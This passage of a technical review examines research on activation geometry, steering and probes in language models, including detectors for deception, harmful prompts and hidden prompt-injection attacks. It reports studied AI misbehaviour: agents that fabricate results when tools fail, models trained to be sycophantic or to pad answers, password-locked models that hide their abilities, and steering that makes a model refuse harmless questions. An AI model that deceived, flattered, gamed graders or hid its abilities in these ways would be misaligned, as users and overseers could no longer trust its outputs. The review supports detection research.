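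They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each series of activations formed a smooth curve, which they call a belief manifold. Adding the two curves did not reproduce the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation, so the model does not store the two quantities in independent parts of the activation.

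The mean of the model's output also shifted quickly when the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The output's standard deviation grew at first and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. An observer who assumed a single fixed distribution would average the whole list, and after 100 of the new numbers would still estimate the mean at about 336.

Sarfati and colleagues then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Adding a fixed vector made the outputs much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. The standard deviation stayed close to 100 when they instead followed a spline through the average activations for the intermediate means. They report this mainly as plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with results from other work.

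The bend in the curve does not fully explain the extra spread. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the score of a number *x* is −(*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) plus a constant. The average of (*x* − 300)² and (*x* − 700)² is (*x* − 500)² + 200², and adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities. If the last-layer scores followed this formula exactly, and the model did not normalise the activation first, the halfway point on the straight line would give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The extra spread must therefore come from the normalisation or from the model's scores departing from the formula, perhaps for numbers far from the mean.

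They also trained linear probes to recognise each mean. The probes were 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, but a probe trained on one pair of neighbouring means worked less well the further from that pair it was applied. Steering along the difference between two probes also distorted the distribution. Steering that changed direction gradually, following the sequence of probes, kept the standard deviation steady between means of about 300 and 500, but not beyond that range.

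An independent public reproduction found the same curved manifolds and the same advantage for steering along the spline. It also confirmed that the curves for mean and standard deviation do not simply add together. It differed from the original on two points, neither of which affects the steering result. Sarfati and colleagues had claimed that a probe for an intermediate mean can be interpolated from its neighbours, but the reproduction's interpolated probes resembled the trained ones much less than in the original, even with the released code. They had also reported that the probes' directions spread over fewer dimensions at the last layer than at the layers before it. This drop disappeared when the reproduction trained the probes with a different optimisation algorithm, so it is at least partly a product of the training method.

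### A metric without labelled averages

Both methods require the investigator to label each activation with its answer or its mean and to know how the labels are ordered. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement by learning the metric. They train a small encoder network to map activations into a space where ordinary distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The encoder's derivatives then replace *J*, and an optimiser adjusts the points of a path to make it as short as possible.

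The encoder needs the list of possible answers because it compares only the probabilities of those tokens and the total probability of all other tokens. It doesn't need labels for individual prompts or information about whether the answers form a loop or a line.

They tested the method on the same four tasks at layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,000 prompts per task. The weekday prompts were 21 paraphrases of each of 49 questions. The two baselines, a straight line and a spline through labelled averages, had the same target probability at the end of the path, so the table gives one value for both.

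| Task (number of answers) | Energy (learned path, better baseline) | Target probability at the end (learned path, baselines) | Intermediate answers visited (learned path, spline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.0085, 0.101 | 0.20, 0.05 | 63%, 37% |
| Months (12) | 0.046, 0.112 | 0.47, 0.13 | 50%, 82% |
| Letters (22) | 0.035, 0.023 | 0.07, 0.06 | 28%, 59% |
| Ages (91) | 0.53, 0.19 | 0.79, 0.14 | 14%, 95% |

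The learned path had the lowest energy when there were 7 or 12 possible answers and the highest when there were 22 or 91. It always put the most probability on the target. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines had lower energy on the larger tasks partly because they barely moved the model, and leave open whether the encoders were undertrained.

Hellinger distance may also contribute. It reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions have no answer in common, so if the model is confident, ages 36 and 40 are as far apart as ages 36 and 91. With 91 answers, most pairs are then at this maximum, and the encoder learns very little about the order of distant answers. The shortest path also need not pass through the ages in between, which fits the fall in the last column from 63 to 14 per cent.

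The higher target probability probably has little to do with the path. All the methods finish at the average activation for the target, so differences at the end must come from how they insert it. The learned path replaced all 4,096 coordinates, while both baselines replaced only 64 components. A straight line that replaced the full activation would separate the effect of the metric from the effect of replacing more of the activation, and Oozeer and colleagues list this test among the next steps. They also trained encoders within the 64 components, and none of the 22 encoder-task combinations they tested steered the model better than the straight line.

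Their baselines also raise a question about Wurgaft and colleagues' result, because they suggest that the advantage of a curve depends on how much of the activation the investigator replaces. When the line and the spline replaced the same 64 components, they had nearly equal energies on weekdays, at 0.1014 and 0.1011, and the spline did slightly worse on months and ages. These findings don't clearly contradict the earlier result, because the model and prompts differed and neither baseline steered well. On weekdays, the model's top answer was a weekday at only about 4 or 5 per cent of the points along either path.

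Oozeer and colleagues also report checking the encoder on weekdays against the exact pullback metric, which they computed by differentiating through the last layers of the model. The exact metric took about three minutes of GPU time per path, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder. The paths from the two methods differed by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between their endpoints. This agreement would be more convincing if they had also compared both paths with a straight line in the full space, since two paths that stayed close to that line would also agree. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the exact metric as not implemented, which is inconsistent with this check.

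A pullback metric can also help choose a single steering vector. Suppose an investigator wants to raise the log-probability of a target by a fixed amount while changing the output distribution as little as possible. If *g* is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the activation, the best small step is proportional to (*J*′*GJ* + *εI*)⁻¹*g*, where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, if two perpendicular directions raise the target equally but a step along the second changes the output twice as much, the best step goes four times as far along the first. *FishBack* (2026), by Sihan Wang and colleagues, proposes pullback Fisher geometry as a basis for optimal steering in transformers.

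### Activation basins

A smooth curve between two answers may not describe how the model treats the activations in between. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that later layers pull activations towards separate regions, called basins.

They drew a circle through an activation, centred on the origin, passed the points on it through several layers, and measured how fast the resulting activation moved as the angle changed. This speed is a pullback length in which later activations replace the output probabilities and *G* measures ordinary distance. A basin is a region of low speed, where the layers squeeze nearby points together, and a barrier is a stretch of high speed between two basins.

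In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations from real text lay in basins separated by barriers. Synthetic activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance usually shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.94 or more in every model. The layers therefore respond to something about real activations that their mean and covariance do not capture.

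Basins could explain why straight-line steering makes answers jump. An activation moving from Monday towards Thursday might stay in Monday's basin for much of the way, then cross a barrier into Thursday's. Finlayson and colleagues did not test weekdays, but the idea fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that weekday activations form seven separate clusters. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

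They did test whether basins help with steering from English to Chinese. The standard method adds a fixed multiple of the difference between the average Chinese and English activations. Their adaptive method chooses the multiple separately for each token, so that the activation lands at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the share of most likely next tokens that were in Chinese. The last row uses the best multiple for each token, chosen with hindsight.

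| Choice of multiple | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The gain over a tuned multiple was statistically significant but small, and it was larger on text unlike the tuning data. Finlayson and colleagues also report a relative drop of 19 per cent in non-Chinese tokens on the web text, where their share fell from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent.

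Their refusal example is closer to the behaviours that safety researchers study. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers fell into different basins along a known refusal direction. Moving only the first response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the later tokens stayed in that basin. They present this as a case study, so it does not show how often the method works.

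### What steering adds to a description of shape

A curve fitted to activations shows how they are arranged, but the model may not use that arrangement, as with Qwen's curved representation of numbers. Measurements of shape can't establish whether position along the curve affects the output, however closely the points fit, but steering can test this. If moving an activation along the curve changes the answers in the predicted order, then position along the curve at that layer can control the output.

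Successful steering along the curve still doesn't show that the model moves along it on ordinary prompts, or that no other path would work. Steering by the same distance in other directions would test whether any large change has a similar effect. Another control is to steer along a smooth curve through the same averages in a shuffled order. If the transitions between stops are equally clean, the effect depends on the averages rather than the fitted shape.

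The fitting method also assumes part of the result. A closed spline makes a loop out of any set of points, so a loop fitted this way is not evidence that the activations form one. In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the order of the answers or the values of the quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues say their approach does not yet cover refusal, sycophancy and persuasion, because the structure of these concepts is less directly visible in the model's outputs.

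Honesty has no obvious sequence of intermediate values, and a metric based on the next token may not detect it. An honest answer and a deceptive one can both begin with "The". If the model gives the same first-token probabilities in both cases, the pullback distance between the two activations can be zero, even though the answers later contradict each other. Yes-or-no questions reduce this problem because the first token separates the two answers. But a path between them mainly describes how the model switches from one word to the other, which may be the same whether or not the model is being honest.

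## Comparing honest with deceptive and benign with harmful activity

Linear probes often separate honest from deceptive activations, or harmless from harmful prompts, almost perfectly, so geometric measurements have little room to improve detection on data similar to the probes' training data. These measurements are more likely to help with new kinds of data, where probes can fail, and with changing the model's behaviour. For either use, the researcher first has to show that the two sets of activations differ because of the behaviour.

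### Separation without a difference in behaviour

A difference in topic alone can separate two clouds of activations. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) recorded the last-token activation for up to 20,000 scientific abstracts in each of six fields. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a flat boundary divided every pair of fields without error. Masking much of the rarer vocabulary left most pairs highly separable, so the separation did not depend on a few technical terms.

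Saglam and colleagues also gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The roughly 15 extra tokens separated the two sets of activations even more consistently than topic did. The activations might well separate even if the model ignored the request, because the recorded token can attend to the added sentence.

Length is a particular problem in collections of harmful prompts. Saglam and colleagues used WildJailbreak, which contains plain prompts and prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training. The median length is 14 tokens for plain benign prompts and 19 for plain harmful ones, but 140 for disguised benign prompts and 165 for disguised harmful ones. A classifier that only counted tokens could separate most plain prompts from most disguised ones.

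Perfect separation of the points used to fit a boundary also means little in a small study. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate about 8,000 points even if their labels are random. Saglam and colleagues excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason. A study with a few hundred runs has to test the boundary on held-out data.

### Honest and deceptive activity

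A probe can perfectly separate two sets of activations even when they are very close together. In Zolfaghari's comparison of models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers, the probe reached an AUC of 1 at layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. The centroids there were only about 0.05 apart, while the average activation had a length of about 31. The probe could use this gap because the activations varied even less in the direction it relied on.

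In four of the five models, the probe reached its maximum within three layers and could not register further change. The Fisher separation ratio, which compares the distance between centroids with the spread within each cloud, kept growing with depth. Effective rank was less informative about honesty because Zolfaghari calculated it for both conditions together, so it doesn't show whether honest or dishonest activations vary in more directions.

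The probes seemed to transfer well. Zolfaghari trained them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on MMLU questions about school and college subjects. The AUC was at least 0.993 in four models and 0.913 in Pythia 1.4B. However, each fine-tuning run leaves its own trace in the activations, and a probe that detects this trace could work on any text from the same two fine-tuned models.

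Zolfaghari tested this explanation by comparing the honesty direction with the direction that separates two control models trained on unrelated data. Their average absolute cosine was below 0.05, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the honesty signal is largely distinct from the training trace. This evidence is weak, because the training trace may point in a different direction for each pair of models. A better test would apply a probe trained on one honest–dishonest pair to a second pair trained from a different random seed. Zolfaghari trained three such pairs of Gemma 2 2B, so the test should be feasible.

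The drop to an AUC of 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result. A probe that had learned the wording of TruthfulQA should do worse on MMLU's unrelated school questions than on rewordings of similar questions. Zolfaghari notes that the models in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings. If the probe came from one pair of models and the paraphrase activations from another, a probe that detected traces of training would fail on the paraphrased questions.

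In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoided traces left by training by keeping each model fixed and changing its instructions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. One prompt told the model to be truthful, another told it to be deceptive, and a third was neutral. They compared the average activity of sparse-autoencoder features across the three prompts.

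In Llama, the truthful and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. The deceptive average moved away from both, most sharply between layers 10 and 16. Prompt length probably doesn't explain this, because the truthful and deceptive prompts are almost equally long and the neutral one is shorter.

The instruction to deceive could still cause the shift by itself, whether or not the model follows it. Llama followed it on simple statements, where its accuracy fell from 97 to 10 per cent. Mistral 7B mostly did not, and its accuracy fell only from 96 to 92 per cent. Long and colleagues measured the shift only in Llama and Gemma. If Mistral's activations moved just as far, the shift would reflect the instruction more than the behaviour.

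Their linear probes predict whether the model will answer "True" or "False", so they are not a baseline for detecting deception. The probes kept some of their accuracy on 14 unseen datasets of compound statements and noisier claims. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the facts may be stored differently under each one. Applying the truthful prompt's probe to activations from the deceptive prompt would show whether that probe still tracks the truth.

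*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying deception in ordinary use. Qwen3 14B acted as an agent, without instructions to deceive, on tasks with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. In some runs it reported the problem honestly, and in others it guessed or made up a result. Li and colleagues averaged the activations at each layer over only the steps before the first visible sign of either outcome.

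Their detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a learned kernel *k*, which measures the similarity between two runs. A new run's score is its MMD² from a set of honest runs minus its MMD² from a set of deceptive runs. The new run's similarity to itself cancels, which leaves

score = 2 × (average *k* with deceptive runs − average *k* with honest runs) + a constant.

The detector therefore classifies by average similarity. If *k* were the ordinary dot product, the detector would be a linear probe along the line between the two centroids, so a linear probe is the obvious baseline. Li and colleagues do not report one, so it is unclear whether the learned kernel helps.

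The detector reached an AUC of 0.89 on 500 test runs, and 0.90 when the researchers left out the last seven steps before the decisive one. The second figure may describe a different mix of runs, because only longer runs have steps left after that cut. The detectors' average AUC was 0.51 when they were given only the first step of a run, and rose to 0.80 after ten steps. The agent knows its task from the start, so this rise suggests that the detectors respond to more than the topic. But the researchers had trained the detectors on averages over all the steps up to a cut-off, so the low first-step score may only mean that the detectors work badly on a single step.

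Li and colleagues tested transfer only between stages of the same five kinds of task. A classifier that reads the text of the same steps would be another useful baseline, because an agent that is going to invent a file may already be searching or retrying differently. The transcript could then be enough to predict the invention.

### Harmful requests

Saglam and colleagues report that benign, harmful and disguised prompts form linearly separable clusters at the last layer of chat models. Topic is a less likely explanation here, because many of the plain benign prompts contain alarming words but are harmless. The separation is weakest between disguised harmful and disguised benign prompts, which overlap, and models tend to comply with the disguised harmful ones.

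They also calculated sliced Wasserstein distances between the clusters, using 3,000 random directions, because even approximating the full distance was too slow. These distances only determine where the clusters appear in a conceptual diagram, so they illustrate the separation but don't test it.

Saglam and colleagues trained a six-layer neural network to detect harmful prompts using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. It separated harmful from benign test prompts with an AUC of 0.98 and blocked nearly all the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, a separate dataset. The network is nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well.

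Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, argue more directly for a linear separation. They find the layer where safe and unsafe text separate best and train a linear classifier there. They report that it works across eight domains, including law, finance and code, and in 16 languages other than English. This breadth supports a single shared direction only if a classifier trained in one domain also works in the others.

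In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) used persistent homology to look for structure that linear classifiers do not describe. Persistent homology links all points closer together than a threshold, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked, and gradually raises the threshold. It records the thresholds at which each separate component or loop appears and disappears. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the separate components merge into one and a loop appears at a threshold of 0.87. The loop disappears at 1.95, when every pair of days is linked.

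Fay and colleagues compared clean inputs with inputs that had hostile instructions hidden in a retrieved document. In all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, the attacked inputs' components merged at larger thresholds. In most of the models, the attacked inputs also had fewer loops, which lasted longer. They call this pattern "topological compression", although the points are further apart. They report a similar pattern in two models trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contains a password.

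In Mistral 7B, the most informative feature at every layer was the average threshold at which components merge. This is the average link length in the shortest network that connects all the points, so it mainly measures how far apart neighbouring points are. A simpler measure, such as the average distance to the nearest neighbour, might work just as well.

A classifier trained on the topological features was 100 per cent accurate at every layer of Mistral. Logistic regression on the raw activations was 87 per cent accurate at layer 1, 99.5 per cent at layer 8 and 100 per cent from layer 16. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the topological classifier labelled groups of 4,096 activations and logistic regression labelled single activations. A classifier that was right only 55 per cent of the time on single activations would almost never be wrong in a majority vote over 4,096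 independent ones.

The groups also overlapped. Fay and colleagues drew 128 groups from about 62,000 examples, so the average example appeared in about eight groups, and the training and test groups probably shared many activations. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the method can detect a single attack.

In a second measurement, more relevant to behaviour, Fay and colleagues applied PCA to each activation's nearest neighbours and took the ratio of the variance outside the main direction to the variance along it. In middle layers, this ratio was higher when the model carried out or ignored hidden instructions than when the input was clean. The ratio was lower for attacks the model refused. All three groups contained hidden instructions, so the presence of an attack alone cannot explain the difference between them.

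Xu compared refusals directly with harmful compliance. The detector scored each response by the difference between its average distance to the five nearest refusals and its average distance to the five nearest harmful answers. It reached an AUC of 0.96 on held-out responses, but only 14 were harmful answers. The published accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught 13 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 27 of the 226 refusals. Its accuracy was 88 per cent, below the 94 per cent it would have reached by labelling every response a refusal.

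Wording may explain much of the separation. Xu identified refusals partly by their language, and the activations come from the first eight tokens of the same responses. A text classifier given those eight tokens might do as well. The distances also depend on the number of reference points, which was 526 for refusals and 33 for harmful answers. The nearest five of 526 points tend to be closer than the nearest five of 33, which may be why the harmful test answers were about as close to refusals as to other harmful answers.

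### One direction or more

The table compares the evidence. Its last column covers tests on data that differ in kind from the training data, and "none" means the study reports no such result.

| Study | What separated the clouds | Geometric measurement | Linear baseline for the same contrast | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghari | Training | Effective rank, centroid distance | AUC of at least 0.9997 | 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU; 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases |
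| Long and colleagues | Instruction | Shift in average features | None; probes predict the answer | The shift also appears on noisier claims |
| Li and colleagues | Output | MMD, AUC 0.85 to 0.90 | None | Other stages of the same tasks |
| Saglam and colleagues | Prompt | Sliced Wasserstein, for a diagram | Clusters linearly separable | HarmBench, with a non-linear classifier |
| Fay and colleagues | Prompt; password in two models | Persistent homology, 100% on groups | 87 to 100% on single activations | Attacks designed to evade a detector |
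| Xu | Output | Nearest-neighbour distance, AUC 0.96 | None | None |

The best argument that one direction is enough comes from changing the model's behaviour. Xu cites Andy Arditi and colleagues, who made a model refuse fewer harmful requests by removing one direction from its activations, and made it refuse harmless requests by adding that direction. Xu steered along the line between the centroids of harmful answers and refusals, which stopped 11 of 14 harmful answers and left all 50 benign responses unaffected.

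Li and colleagues also steered along a difference between centroids, using one vector per layer. Their detector flagged 264 runs. Without steering, 216 of these would have been deceptive, and steering made 121 of those 216 honest. If moving activations in a straight line can change behaviour this much, modelling their curved structure may add little.

In the same experiment, 13 of the 48 honest runs that the detector flagged by mistake became deceptive after steering towards honesty. A large disturbance may therefore change the outcome whatever its direction, and this could explain some of the 121 successes. Steering by the same distance in random directions would show how many.

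The case for richer structure is strongest when the data change. Zolfaghari reviews earlier work in which probes trained on simple honesty prompts transferred well to some deceptive settings but fell to near chance on other kinds of dishonesty. If different kinds of deception shift activations in different directions, a probe trained on one kind will miss the others. Fay and colleagues report that their topological pattern persisted in attacks designed to evade an activation-based detector. In preliminary tests by Saglam and colleagues, straight-line steering produced incoherent text on malicious prompts.

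Several straight directions could account for the transfer failures, so none of this requires curvature. Curvature is also not needed to explain why a two-dimensional PCA plot fails to separate labels, as when Long and colleagues could not separate true from false open-domain claims. The direction that separates the labels may not be one of the two with the greatest variance.

The null results for geometry-aware methods are mostly weak evidence against them. In Fay and colleagues' comparison, linear classifiers were already perfect from layer 16, so no other method could beat them. Oozeer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their encoders steered no better than a straight line within the same 64 components, but their tasks did not involve deception. Wasserstein curves detected hallucinations poorly, though this may be due to how the researchers applied the distance. Intrinsic dimension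 did well on malicious prompts but was not compared with a linear probe.

On present evidence, a linear probe is the better choice for detection because it is simpler and no study here shows a geometric method beating it on the same task. The clearest practical use for geometry is deciding how far to steer. Li and colleagues got their best results with a step of twice the difference between centroids, and Xu with a step of 1.5 times that difference. Zolfaghari scaled the steps to the length of a typical activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest non-zero step was about 600 times the distance between the honest and dishonest centroids.

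The models often produced repeated fragments of text after these steps, and the share of incorrect answers didn't rise steadily with step size in any model. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction affects honesty. Steps of one or two times the distance between centroids would be a fairer test.

Whether richer structure improves transfer is still an open question. Researchers could test this by training a linear probe and a geometric detector on the same labelled runs, then evaluating both on a kind of deception absent from those runs. They should also test a probe that uses several linear directions, because otherwise the geometric detector might do better only because the linear probe was limited to one direction.

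## Checking a published analysis of sycophancy and length gaming

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* applies all three measurements to versions of one model that the researchers trained to misbehave. The paper is an anonymous submission to ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and no peer-reviewed version appears to be public. The researchers report enough numbers for readers to check many of their conclusions by arithmetic.

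### The experiment

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective while defeating its purpose. The submission covers two forms of it, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the facts) and length gaming (padding answers because graders tend to prefer long ones).

The researchers trained three versions of a Qwen3 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable. The aligned version learned from 2,866 pairs in public preference datasets. The length-gaming version learned from 2,866 synthetic pairs in which the preferred answer was about 3.4 times as long. The sycophancy version learned from 2,662 synthetic pairs in which the preferred answer contained added flattery. The researchers don't state the model's size, but its 36 layers and 4,096 coordinates match Qwen3 8B.

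They recorded the feed-forward update at every layer and averaged it over the tokens of each prompt. This section uses their layer numbering, which starts at 0, so layer 6 is the seventh layer.

### Layer 6 in the researchers' terms

The table gives their main measurements. The pooled column puts all three versions into one cloud.

| Layer | Dimension (each version) | Dimension (pooled) | SW2, aligned to sycophancy | SW2, aligned to length | SW2, sycophancy to length |
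|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8 to 24.9 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 9.2 to 9.6 | 9.75 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 18 | 21.7 to 22.3 | 3.21 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 35 | 12.0 to 12.6 | 9.66 | 0.293 | 0.793 | 0.525 |

At layer 6, linear probes identified the version perfectly, and a single principal component explained all the variance. The neighbour graph had no path from the aligned centroid to either of the other two centroids. By layer 7, the dimension was back to about 25.

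The researchers conclude that the model commits to a persona at layer 6. They say DPO training made this layer devote its capacity to routing behaviour, which disconnected the aligned activations from the misaligned ones. They describe the gaming strategies as "isolated topological islands" and infer that sycophancy and length gaming do not share a deception circuit. They also warn that steering along one direction assumes a continuous space between aligned and misaligned behaviour, which they believe does not exist at this layer.

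### The measured behaviour is the same

The three versions behaved almost identically in the main evaluation. The researchers generated answers to 450 prompts and scored each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.408 for the aligned version, 0.409 for the length-gaming version and 0.407 for the sycophancy version, and none of the differences was close to statistically significant. The length-gaming version's answers were only about 1 per cent longer than the aligned version's.

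They say their central finding is a model that has absorbed a bad objective and hides it. But the scores are equally consistent with training that hardly changed the model's behaviour on these prompts. Two of the three benchmarks ask for stories or for sentences containing given words, so the model has little opportunity to endorse a user's false belief.

A second evaluation did find a difference, with average sycophancy scores of 0.452, 0.498 and 0.632. It appears to use hand-written prompts, such as one in which the user claims the Earth is flat and asks the model to agree. If this difference is real, the behaviour is visible whenever a prompt invites it, which contradicts the claim that it is hidden. However, the researchers list only eight such prompts, and the scores within each version had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.28. With one answer per prompt, the gap between the aligned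 and sycophancy versions would be about 1.3 standard errors.

Behaviour can also change with little change in geometry. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), models trained towards sycophancy with rewards alone gradually changed their behaviour, while their geometric overlap with the original model stayed at about 0.94 to 0.95. Measuring geometric differences therefore can't replace measuring behavioural ones.

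The training certainly differs between the three clouds. The gaming versions had four times the learning rate of the aligned version, three passes through the data instead of two, larger LoRA matrices and no early stopping. Zolfaghari's controls showed that separate fine-tuning runs leave distinguishable traces even when the data have nothing to do with the behaviour. The aligned version's distance from the gaming versions may therefore partly reflect these settings, and not only the difference in data.

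### What the methods measure

Two of the methods have misleading names. The researchers say they estimate dimension with TwoNN, but their formula averages ln(*r*ₖ/*r*ⱼ) over a point's nearer neighbours, which is the *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator. Setting *k* to 2 would make the formula divide by zero, so it can't be TwoNN. They do not report the *k* they used. Their "curvature" is the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in a neighbourhood. This is local PCA, and it would give a perfectly flat five-dimensional sheet a score close to 5, even though the sheet has no curvature.

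It is also unclear which activations some results describe. The main text and one appendix refer to averages over the prompt's tokens, but the steering appendix refers to the final token. This matters because a massive activation at the first token is included in an average but is not part of the final token's update.

### A small gap in a wide cloud

At layer 6, the aligned and sycophancy centroids lie 4.24 apart. The activations have a standard deviation of about 197.5 along the line through the centroids, which the researchers call the sycophancy direction, so the gap is about 2 per cent of the spread. If both clouds were Gaussian and equally large, the best possible threshold on this line would identify the version correctly 50.4 per cent of the time.

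This is consistent with the researchers' own probe at layer 6, which was given only the position along this direction and did no better than always guessing the more common class. The perfect accuracy of the full probes must come from other directions.

Whether the gap is larger than chance would produce depends on whether the prompts are paired. The centroids come from 900 prompts. With 900 unrelated prompts for each version, the standard error of the gap would be 197.5 × √(2/900), or about 9.3, and chance could easily produce a gap of 4.24.

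However, the researchers seem to have given all three versions the same prompts, because they calculate how each coordinate correlates between versions across prompts. In 102 selected coordinates, the correlation between the aligned and sycophancy versions averaged 0.97. If the same correlation holds along the sycophancy direction, the standard error falls to about 1.6 and the gap is 2.6 standard errors. The gap may then be a real effect of training, but it is tiny compared with the differences between prompts.

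The correlation between position along the direction and how sycophantic the answers were was also about zero at every layer. The researchers suggest that the model encodes the intensity of the behaviour non-linearly. A simpler explanation is that the scores barely varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 in each version.

### Distances below their minimum

The centroid distances at layer 6 conflict with the sliced Wasserstein distances. The researchers report a centroid distance of 7.25 between the two gaming versions, and distances of 14.3 and 21.1 from the aligned version to the gaming versions, but they don't say which of these two distances belongs to which gaming version. By the mean-shift formula, an unscaled SW2 in 4,096 dimensions is at least the centroid distance divided by 64.

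| Pair | Centroid distance | Smallest possible SW2 | Reported SW2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and length | 7.25 | 0.113 | 0.082 |
| Aligned and sycophancy | 14.3 or 21.1 | 0.223 or 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Aligned and length | 14.3 or 21.1 | 0.223 or 0.330 | 0.040 |

Error from using too few random directions can't explain this on its own, because the squared distance between the aligned and length-gaming versions would have to be about 30 times too small.

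The table may list squared distances, since the submission's formula defines the square. The minimum for the aligned and length-gaming pair would then be 0.050 or 0.109, both still above the reported 0.040. Projection error from using only about 50 random directions could explain the gap between 0.040 and 0.050, but this explanation requires both that the table lists squared distances and that the error was large enough.

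Subsampling explains the conflict better. The researchers built the neighbour graph from a subsample of the activations and probably calculated the three centroid distances from it too. They don't report the subsample's size, but if they drew 300 activations separately for each version, chance alone would typically put two centroids about 16 apart along the sycophancy direction. Distances of 7.25, 14.3 and 21.1 are about what this would produce.

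The remaining numbers are then consistent. The gap of 4.24 implies an SW2 of at least 0.066 between the aligned and sycophancy versions, just below the reported 0.073. At layer 35, their centroids are about 19 apart, which gives 0.297, compared with the reported 0.293. On this reading, nearly all of the separation at layer 35 is a difference between means.

The angle between the two gaming directions supports the same conclusion. The researchers measure an angle of 85.2 degrees between the shift from aligned to sycophancy and the shift from aligned to length gaming, but the three centroid distances form a triangle in which that angle is only about 8 degrees. If the angle were 85.2 degrees, the two gaming centroids would be 24.5 apart instead of 7.25. Chance would produce a narrow triangle in a cloud of points that varies almost entirely along one line.

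### Infinite and reconnected paths

The graph results are inconsistent. The researchers say that the aligned activations occupy a disconnected component, but they also report that the shortest path between the sycophancy and length-gaming centroids runs 50 per cent through aligned points. The graph is undirected, so those aligned points have finite paths to both gaming versions. The infinite distance can apply only to the aligned endpoint and the points connected to it.

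They found the same disconnection with *k* set to 10, 20 and 40, and in five separate subsamples, so a single outlier or a very small *k* is less likely to be the cause. These checks do not show which versions and prompts make up each component. An infinite path also can't prove the researchers' claim of "the absence of a shared representational subspace", because separate clusters can lie on the same line.

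To explain the disconnection, they removed the sycophancy direction from every activation and rebuilt the graph. The path length from aligned to sycophancy fell from infinity to 0.097. They take this as evidence that the sycophancy direction is the barrier between safe and unsafe behaviour.

The short path follows from the procedure. The sycophancy direction is the difference between the aligned and sycophancy means, so removing it makes those means coincide, and paths from them should start at nearly the same place. After the removal, the path to the length-gaming centroid measured 6.656 from the aligned mean and 6.655 from the sycophancy mean, which supports this explanation.

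Removing the direction also removed 86.84 per cent of the cloud's variance. Removing a cloud's longest axis tends to close gaps in the cloud, whatever that axis represents.

### Duplicates

Near-duplicates explain the low pooled dimension but not the fall within each version. If all three versions processed the same prompts, every point in the pooled cloud has two near-copies in the early layers, where training has hardly changed the activations. In the earlier example of a 25-dimensional cloud, two near-copies reduced the estimate at a point to about 1.6. At layer 0, the researchers report 1.56 for the pooled cloud and about 25 for each version. The match is partly luck, since the estimate depends on *k* and on how close the copies are to the original point.

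The published analysis interprets the rise in the pooled dimension to 9.75 at layer 6 as the three versions converging on a shared subspace. The rise could equally mean that the copies have moved far enough apart to stop being nearest neighbours.

Within one version, each prompt should appear only once. Some prompts may still be near-duplicates, because the researchers generated them by varying a set of basic prompts. But near-duplicates would tend to lower the estimate at every layer, and the estimate was about 25 just before and just after layer 6.

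### Massive activations

The submission reports that the three versions separate at layers 6, 34 and 35. These correspond to the seventh layer and the last two, where Sun and colleagues found that the ordinary Qwen3 8B writes and cancels its massive activations. The submission attributes the pattern at layer 6 to DPO training but includes no measurements of the original model.

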